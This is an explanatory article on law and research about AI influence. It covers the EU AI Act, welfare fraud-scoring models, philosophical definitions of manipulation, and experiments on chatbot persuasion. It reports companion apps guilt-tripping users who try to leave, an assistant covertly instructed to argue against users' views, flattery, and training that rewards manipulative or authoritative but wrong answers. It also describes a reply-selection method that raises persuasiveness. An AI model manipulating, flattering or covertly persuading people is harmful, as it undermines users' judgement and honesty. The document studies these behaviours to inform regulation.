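# Restricting and supervising AI systems that influence individuals

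## How AI systems influence people, and how the law can limit them

One branch of technology law and policy restricts and supervises how artificial intelligence (AI) influences people's beliefs, feelings and choices, and how it is used to decide whether they get a job, a loan or a benefit payment. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to an international scientific review of AI safety (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The fullest set of rules so far is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission calls the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. European data protection law and some US state laws cover some of the same issues.

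### Two routes of influence

The legal definition of an AI system covers outputs that can affect a person in two ways. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, reproduces the definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Content and recommendations mostly go to the person they are meant to affect, while predictions and decisions mostly go to somebody else, who then acts on that person.

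One way AI systems affect people is by influencing their thoughts and feelings. A chatbot argues for a view, a video feed picks the next clip, or a companion app sends a sad message. It is the person who then changes an opinion, buys something or stays for another ten minutes. Much of this influence is harmless or welcome, since an argument can be good even if a machine makes it. The case for restriction begins with manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning.

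The other way AI systems influence people is through decisions about them, which need not change what they think. A bank may refuse a loan because of how its software scored the application, or an employer may reject a candidate because of how its software ranked their CV. The applicant may not even know that a system was involved. The Commission justifies regulation partly on the ground that often nobody can find out why an AI system made a particular prediction or decision, which makes it hard to assess whether a job applicant or benefit claimant has been treated unfairly.

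Someone who talks to a chatbot can, in principle, check a claim or close the app, and a sensible rule protects that ability. A person whom an AI system ranks low can only object afterwards, and only after learning that the ranking exists, so the useful protections in that case are accuracy, explanation and appeal.

### Three test cases

Any rule in this field has to give a sensible answer in cases like the following.

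A companion chatbot is one offered for, or capable of, a continuing personal relationship with its user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, exchanging four pairs of messages and then saying goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The researchers then tested manipulative replies on human volunteers. Those who were told "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for an average of 42 seconds after their goodbye, compared with 16 seconds for those who got a neutral farewell.

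In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, start from that episode and test a less conspicuous kind of persuasion, in which an assistant is secretly instructed to argue one side of a policy question. They built a general-purpose assistant, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then ran an eight-week experiment with 3,160 of them. For one group, the assistant was instructed to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). A single openly persuasive conversation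 moved them about ten times as far. Because the effect of the hidden instruction was so small, the experiment is a useful case for considering whether such an instruction wrongs the user even when it barely works.

The last case belongs to the second route. From 2017 to 2021, officials in the Dutch city of Rotterdam ranked all of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by a fraud-risk score between 0 and 1. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments, and that the city referred the top tenth for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* also lists mental health history and hobbies among the inputs. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors had found that citizens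 could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias the results.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the British Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, to review. The department says that staff will make all decisions. A month earlier, in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), it denied using AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true because the denial covers only direct referrals, but a model that chooses whose claim an official examines has already singled that person out.

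### Restriction, supervision and abuse

Restricting AI systems means deciding in advance what a company or public body may build, sell or do, while supervising them means watching them in use and stepping in when something goes wrong.

A ban is the bluntest restriction because it removes a practice whatever precautions the operator offers. Lawmakers can also leave the product on sale but restrict its design, for instance by forbidding a companion app to plead with users who say goodbye, or restrict who may use it, for instance by closing such apps to children. Under a condition of use, a city could keep its fraud score if it tested the data for bias, kept records and told people that it had scored them. A duty to disclose is the lightest burden on the operator, but it is also the least effective measure in the two chatbot cases. The companion app's user already knows that the companion is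 software, and a notice that an assistant is an AI doesn't reveal the instruction behind its answers.

These tools overlap. For makers of ordinary image generators, for example, the EU's newest ban is in practice a design requirement. The ban, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems intended to generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers any other system where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output.

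Human oversight lets a person within the process understand, check, override or stop an AI system in use. Regulatory supervision is done from outside by a public authority that checks whether companies and public bodies follow the rules and has powers to inspect and punish. A caseworker who reads a claimant's file before opening an investigation exercises human oversight, but sees only one file at a time and is unlikely to notice if, for example, the model flags single mothers twice as often as other people. An authority with access to all the scores could notice this if it looked. The companion app has no natural place for a human overseer, because nobody reads the plea before the user does. For products like that, protection depends mostly on design rules and the public authority.

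Both restriction and supervision aim at abuse, and the word covers more than bad intentions. An operator may misuse a system that is otherwise sound: take the secret instruction away from the policy-pushing assistant, and an ordinary assistant remains. A product may also exploit its users by design. The pleading apps are the likeliest example, since their makers earn money through advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which reward longer use. The pleas came after only a brief exchange, too, which De Freitas and colleagues read as a sign of default behaviour. (They saw the apps' replies and not the companies' decisions, so the audit cannot settle whether anyone chose to make the characters plead.)

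AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. Amsterdam set out to build a welfare-fraud model that would treat people fairly, and revised it when tests showed bias. Some biases remained in a live pilot, including against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. A law that punished only bad intent would not have covered Amsterdam's system, and it would be hard to apply to the companion apps. Bengio and colleagues instead divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A product that harms its user while working just as its maker wishes does not fit easily into any of these categories.

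### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act grades its rules by risk, which it defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 5 bans the practices in the highest category. The Commission counts nine of them, including harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring. The next category is high-risk systems, which the Act allows only under set requirements because of their purpose or the product they are part of. Examples include software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores borrowers, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

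The next tier carries disclosure duties, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious from the circumstances. Providers of systems that generate text, sound or images must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it, and the same generally applies to AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people must inform them. None of these duties requires an operator to reveal what it has told an assistant to argue.

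All other AI systems fall into a tier of minimal or no risk, for which the Act adds no rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* gives spam filters and AI-powered games as examples. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions and customer-service chatbots among the applications that face few rules or none.

A system's tier depends on how it is used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that Article 5 prohibits practices rather than the technology itself, so the same software can move between tiers. Credit scoring, for example, is normally high-risk but becomes illegal if it meets the conditions of the social-scoring ban. A companion app or a policy-pushing assistant starts in the chatbot tier, which carries a duty to disclose, and reaches the top tier only if it manipulates or exploits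 people in one of the banned ways. The fraud score is a likely candidate for the high-risk tier, which covers certain uses that govern access to public services. Most of that tier concerns the second route of influence. For a chatbot that influences its user's feelings, the Act has a ban and a light duty to disclose, with little in between.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The Act gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in private life. The company behind a companion app is its provider, but a person who chats with the app at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. An organisation can also be both. Rotterdam built its model with help from the consultancy Accenture, and a city that did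 the same today and ran the model under its own name would seem to meet both definitions.

Which rules apply also depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This gives providers some influence over their own obligations. The Act limits that influence with the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's guidelines on the bans go further. Under the guidelines, misuse counts as a form of use, and providers are expected to keep off the market any system that is "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way. On that reading, stating in the small print that a companion is "for entertainment only" should not exempt it from Article 5.

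### The calendar

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, moved several of those dates.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
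| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules would have applied to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, so the amendment delayed them by sixteen months. The European Parliament and Council blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. The amendment also gave providers of generative systems already on the market before August 2026 extra time, until 2 December 2026, to mark their systems' output.

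Enforcement has been slow as well. Breaking a ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, yet a year after the first bans took effect the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced action under them. National authorities do most of the supervising. The Commission's AI Office has had powers to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it now also has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise an assistant from a large AI developer, and a national authority a city's fraud score.

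High-risk systems already in use when the requirements take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless, but they have until 2 August 2030. A city that starts ranking benefit claimants by fraud score in the summer of 2027 could therefore run the same model for three years before the high-risk requirements apply to it. Until then, the bans and data protection law would be the main limits.

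## What separates manipulation from persuasion

The definition of manipulation largely determines whether the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation covers a companion app that pleads with its user, or an assistant with a secret instruction. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation since at least the 1970s and still disagree. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that the choice of definition has practical consequences. Engineers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for different faults from those who think of it as social pressure, and will probably build a different product.

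### Five kinds of influence

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to get customers to move their savings into one of its funds. The chatbot might compare the fund's fees and past returns with those of the savings account. This is rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. The customer decides by weighing those reasons and can say no.

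Coercion leaves people's reasoning intact but takes away their options until only one makes sense, as it would if the bank threatened to freeze the savings of anyone who refused. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. If a chatbot falsely announced that the savings account was closing, customers would reason correctly from a false premise. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, for instance by ticking the box for the fund in advance, but leaves every option available at the same price.

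Manipulation bypasses or weakens the customer's reasoning. The chatbot might wait until a customer mentions a fear of being poor in old age, and then bring up that fear in every message. The customer still has every option and may believe nothing false, but is now deciding out of fear when the decision should be based on the figures.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two forms of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. It adds that real conversations often mix the two forms. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

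Nudges can be manipulative, but they need not be. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in nutrition labels, which help people to think. They regard a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level as plausibly manipulative, since it relies on a bias that customers don't notice. Defenders of nudges answer that something has to go at eye level, just as a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), replies that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The same reply applies to chatbots, which have to choose some wording for their answers.

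### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Some of these weaknesses are biases that most people share, but data collection also makes it easier to find personal ones, such as a debt or a particular fear. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could detect when teenage users felt "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertising, but a company that did could show teenagers an advert when they felt this way, without their knowing that the timing was deliberate.

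This account explains well why manipulation is hard to resist. People can correct for an influence they know about, and they can accept or refuse it. The account also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, since the victim of a threat knows about the threat.

Some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) borrows the case of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another case, a worker who wants a promotion keeps drinking in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, and does not hide why.

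Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt-trip others openly are usually trying to hide their tactics and failing, so that they attempt manipulation without achieving it. Klenk objects that whether manipulation has occurred would then depend on the victim's alertness. If a customer saw through a car salesman's appeal to pride, the salesman would not have manipulated anyone, and a customer who missed it would be partly to blame. Governments might also conclude that they should educate the public and leave the salesmen alone.

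Experiments partly support the hidden-influence account. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about half, and telling people which way the model would argue made no significant further difference. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. For one group, the interface labelled manipulative tactics as they appeared and named the incentives behind them. That group's beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim.

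Exposing the hidden aim considerably weakens the influence but doesn't eliminate it. The experiments can't show how much of the original effect was manipulation, because people who learn that an adviser is biased have good reason to discount even its sound arguments. The labels also explained how the hidden aim could hurt the user.

Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that the influence produces. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what matters for the choice. In his 1996 account, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards, as Iago does when he stirs groundless suspicion and jealousy in Othello. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes views of this kind, which treat manipulation as trickery, as the most influential family. On these views, lying and guilt-tripping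 are manipulative for the same reason, whether or not the victim notices.

Its supporters disagree about who sets the standard. If the influencer's own view decides, the father in the New York case may not be a manipulator, because he sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty. Nagging is a harder problem, because a parent who gives in to a teenager's tenth request for a new phone need not have acquired a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Noggle took up the problem in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and his newest version, from 2025, treats all manipulation as inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. A parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea has made an akratic choice, but the same nagging does not produce one in a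 parent who calmly decides that a quiet evening is worth the money.

Klenk shifts attention from the victim to how the influencer chose the method. On his account, a manipulator uses a method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan carefully.

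The best argument for this account is the case of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments happen to win this election. The voters believe nothing false and nobody has pressured them, yet it is hard to call the politician's conduct honest persuasion. The account also fits software such as video recommenders, which pick whatever will keep people watching, regardless of whether a clip gives them any reason to watch it.

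The weakness of Klenk's indifference account is its breadth. People who dress smartly for an interview try to impress the panel in a way that reveals little about how they work, but few would call that manipulation. Klenk uses this example to argue that not everything between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulative, but it seems to count against his own account too. He accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and adds that manipulation in his sense may be permissible. That is consistent, but a lawmaker who adopted his definition would need another test to decide which cases to forbid. Klenk says the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative is one of the problems still to be solved.

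Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses and being hard to see through, which a case may have to varying degrees. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a law if it picks out the forms of manipulation that government ought to regulate. If Sunstein is right, the way to choose among the accounts is to apply them to the kinds of influence that AI systems actually exert.

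### Hard cases

A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. This distorts your idea of the risk, which is enough to count as manipulation for Noggle, and it is also hidden influence if you can't easily tell that the speaker has selected the facts. But one-sided speech isn't always manipulative. Everyone in court knows that a barrister's closing speech is one-sided, and the other side gets to reply. A general-purpose assistant usually has no opponent in the conversation, and its users expect a fair summary, so selecting true facts becomes manipulation when the operator relies on that expectation.

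Flattery is hard to classify because the user likes it. El-Sayed and colleagues list it among the features that build trust in a system, and trust makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation. Someone who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant comes to believe something false and is less inclined to check it, even if they enjoy the praise. The hidden-influence account doesn't easily cover flattery, since a user may know that the assistant praises everybody and still half believe the praise. Cohen, by contrast, counts many harmless courtesies as manipulation and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. It seems more useful to ask how the praise affects a decision, since a cheerful greeting doesn't make the user any less likely to check the business plan.

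An emotional appeal can also be accurate. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may frighten people who already know the facts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not regard them as obviously manipulative. Noggle's account explains why, since the fear suits the danger. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and says the user should be ashamed of ordering a meal. Even if the meal was unhealthy, shame may be out of proportion to it. On the indifference account, whether the remark is manipulative depends on why the system produced it, and even a proportionate appeal would be manipulative if the system selected it only because it works. That seems too strict, because an accurate and proportionate emotion helps a person see what is at stake, whatever the motive behind the appeal.

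In other cases the user notices the technique but still can't resist it. Klenk describes an expert in online marketing who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The hidden-influence account implies that nobody has manipulated her, which is hard to accept when her expertise didn't protect her. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this result by defining manipulation to include influence that counters a person's reasoning as well as influence that bypasses it. This matters for regulation because a duty to disclose helps only against influence that stops working once people notice it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

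An AI companion that pleads "Please don't leave" is a similar case to the baby adverts. The request is obvious to the user, and at most the company's commercial motive is hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions and cannot form bonds with people. If so, a user's guilt about leaving is misplaced, even if the user knows that the companion is software. The only reason the message gives for staying is also a need that does not exist. The plea is therefore manipulation on Noggle's and Klenk's accounts, but probably not on the account that manipulation must be hidden, which Klenk considers perhaps the most influential and finds in policy documents.

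Researchers who test models face the same difficulty. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in long conversations, defines manipulation as covert, yet its list of strategies includes false pressure and coercion, which people can often notice. Applying the definition strictly would exclude some of the behaviour on the list.

The secretly instructed assistant is a much easier case for the hidden-influence account. Users could not easily discover the instruction, and it exploits a weakness, their ordinary trust in a helpful tool. Each argument may be sound, but the assistant was instructed to oppose each user's own view, so it was meant to argue against a basic income to supporters and for one to opponents. Whoever gives such an instruction is not trying to show users which side has the better reasons. Users are also mistaken about the source, because they take advocacy for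 an even-handed answer. All three accounts point to manipulation, or at least an attempt at it.

If a model confidently states a wrong date, the user acquires a false belief, but this isn't deception because nobody deliberately caused it. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, however, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone may win approval for wrong answers. In that case the error is accidental, but the model learned the tone because it influences people.

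### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention, and Noggle holds that it requires an attempt. Software may have neither in the ordinary sense. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers a solution, arguing that a system can have an intention to manipulate derived from its designer's, which investigators can establish from evidence or from the app's stated purpose. It quotes marketing for the companion app Replika that promises "an actual emotional connection".

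This works well for the policy-pushing assistant, since somebody wrote the instruction, but less well for the companion app, because the company may never have decided that its characters should plead. Carroll and colleagues explain how a model can learn manipulative behaviour that its designers did not intend. Its training text contains plenty of manipulation, in novels for example, and training that rewards approval or watch time can reinforce any behaviour that increases them. A looser standard would help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires only that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how. A company that rewards long conversations and never checks how its app prolongs them could meet that standard.

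Regulators could also ignore intentions and judge by effect alone. Outsiders can measure an effect without knowing what anyone intended or seeing the company's files, but they can learn little from its size about how it came about. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, open persuasion had a much larger effect than the hidden instruction, so regulators who judged by effect alone would consider the open conversation more manipulative. A mathematics tutor that arranges exercises to improve learning also has to change what its students believe to be of any use.

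Counting only harmful effects narrows the test, but harm is hard to define. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. For a news feed, "without it" might mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Which changes in political opinion count as harm is itself a political question.

The remaining approach is to ask whether the system optimises towards the effect. Carroll and colleagues begin with incentives and use a recommender as their example. At time *t* the system observes the user's state *s*ₜ, such as a mood or an interest, shows a post *a*ₜ and receives a reward *r*ₜ, such as a click. If training counts only the immediate reward, the system gains nothing from changing the user. If training counts the sum of present and future rewards, a new route opens:

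*a*ₜ → *s*ₜ₊₁ → *r*ₜ₊₁

The posts a system shows a user can change that user, who may then click more. This gives the system an incentive to influence people, though training may never lead it to act on that incentive.

Carroll and colleagues offer a functional notion of intent, which implies nothing about consciousness. They hold that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Their co-author Henry Ashton has proposed four conditions for intending a result: the system could have acted otherwise, it can detect the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits from the result. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same conditions to explain what "purposefully" manipulative techniques could mean when a machine uses them.

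The companion app plainly satisfies the first condition, because it could have said a neutral goodbye. It can also detect whether the user keeps typing. Only the company's records and further tests could establish whether the app in effect predicts that a plea will work, and whether it was rewarded for longer chats in training. An investigator with access could retrain the model without that reward and see whether the pleas stopped. Such tests are limited because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a language model's predictions are not readily accessible, and researchers have not agreed on how much evidence of planning is enough.

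Klenk sets a weaker requirement, based on a feature's function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers intended. Research on deception has moved in a similar direction. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, bases its definition on signalling theory from the study of animal deception. Under that definition, a system deceives if it induces false beliefs that secure an outcome in its own favour.

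What a system is optimised for seems the best guide to whether it is manipulating people, provided that one also looks at how it influences their reasoning. This test covers a manipulative plea that nobody planned and excludes a useful tutor. It does not settle who is responsible. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a machine does not absolve its designers, so the company's own intent or recklessness still matters when a court decides who is liable.

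### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways persuasion can harm someone. Process harm comes from how the influence works, when it damages the person's autonomy by exploiting a bias or bypassing their judgement. Outcome harm is the damage that follows, such as lost money or an injury.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. An AI system causes outcome harm without process harm if it uses good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily and that person goes on to develop an eating disorder. The reverse happens when manipulation helps its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who manipulates a friend into staying away from an abusive partner she has decided to leave but is tempted to return to. The manipulator may have done right on balance, but it would have been better to find an honest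 way of helping her.

That judgement rests on a common view that manipulation is always wrong to some degree, even when something else outweighs the wrong. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and so does not undermine their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, contends that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This demand is fair if "autonomy" means a capacity that people might lose, but it has less force against the simpler complaint that an operator has treated a user's judgement as an obstacle.

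Developers testing a model before release can observe what it says but not its effects on the public, so they need the idea of process harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that researchers can't ethically cause volunteers serious harm just to measure it. Outcomes also vary from person to person. El-Sayed and colleagues note that advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. But a model that invents an expert to support that advice has done something wrong in both conversations.

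El-Sayed and colleagues also expected that reducing process harm would prevent many bad outcomes, because people make worse choices when someone exploits their biases. The later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind make that less certain. The researchers counted manipulative cues to measure process harm and used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The number of cues did not consistently predict those changes, so a developer can't rely on the count alone to judge how much influence a model has.

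Laws more often define manipulation by its outcome. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results and requires significant harm or the likelihood of it. Such a threshold makes sense because a court can assess a financial loss more easily than a disputed theory of autonomy, and a ban on every manipulative process would cover trivial compliments as well as serious abuse.

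The pattern has exceptions. Carroll and colleagues describe financial rules against market manipulation, which regulators generally understand as conduct that gives a false impression of supply, demand or price. American law requires intent for this offence, but British law does not. Most American rules on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent either, though courts still treat it as important evidence. Personalisation makes any of these rules harder to enforce. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advert, but that test is hard to apply when a system has written the advert for one person at one moment. A company may generate so many versions that it can't recover the one the customer saw.

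A threshold of significant harm also suits small amounts of influence poorly. The companion's plea delayed people only briefly, and the secret instruction barely changed their opinions, so neither looks serious for one person on one occasion. A rule based on outcomes would have to account for repetition, as when a user says goodbye to the app every night or an instruction runs in an assistant with millions of users.

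## How much AI conversations change beliefs and actions

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found that people's opinions usually moved noticeably when researchers paid them to discuss a political question with a chatbot that argued one side, but barely moved when the chatbot had to wait for them to bring the question up. These findings help legislators see in which settings a chatbot has much influence and in which it has little.

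Some experiments report results in standard deviations and others in percentage points. A shift of ten percentage points can mean that the average answer moved ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, or that ten more people in every hundred signed a petition.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covered 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for an assigned position. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants' opinions moved 9.4 points towards the assigned position in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed,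 they moved 15.2 points.

A short written message can produce part of the effect of an AI conversation. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 2.9 points. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers also looked for what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, and ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

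The team also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. Freely available models moved opinions by 7.3 points without this method and by 2.3 points more with it. A model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. A law that covered only the largest models would therefore miss some persuasive models.

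The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The most successful of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so these results are strong evidence, but not proof, that making more claims increases persuasion.

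The newest models in that study date from spring 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

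### Persuasion and accuracy

If chatbots persuade by presenting many factual claims, it matters whether those claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of the claims, the model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 78% of its claims right under other instructions but only 62% when told to argue using information. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions, training and personal data. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The chatbot would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them would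 be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The models' false claims don't seem to be what makes them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the model's accuracy hardly changed. But in the rest of the data, too, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

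A duty of accuracy would protect people from false beliefs, but it probably wouldn't make chatbots much less persuasive. A chatbot can argue one side using only true facts, so legislators who worry about one-sidedness need another rule. The number of claims is also a problem, because few people could check more than twenty of them during a short chat.

### The dispute over personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual and found that they made it only slightly more persuasive. They gave some models the person's initial rating and explanation of it, and trained others on conversations labelled with such answers and nine personal details, including age, gender and party. In the third method, the model that chose between draft replies had all of this information. Averaged over the three, personalisation added 0.43 points to an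 effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Matz and colleagues, which found that AI-written messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict partly because studies define personalisation differently. A personality profile is a different kind of information from party membership, and a model may use it differently.

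The benefit of matching messages to recipients may also depend on the issue. In a 2023 experiment by Tappin and colleagues, cited by Velez and colleagues, political messages moved opinions on a universal basic income whether they were chosen randomly or carefully selected. But opinions on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when the messages were matched to the recipients.

Tailoring an argument to a person can help only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect they found as support for theories that people differ little in this way. Their sample was much larger than those of earlier studies, so their result deserves the most weight for political arguments matched to a person's opinions and background.

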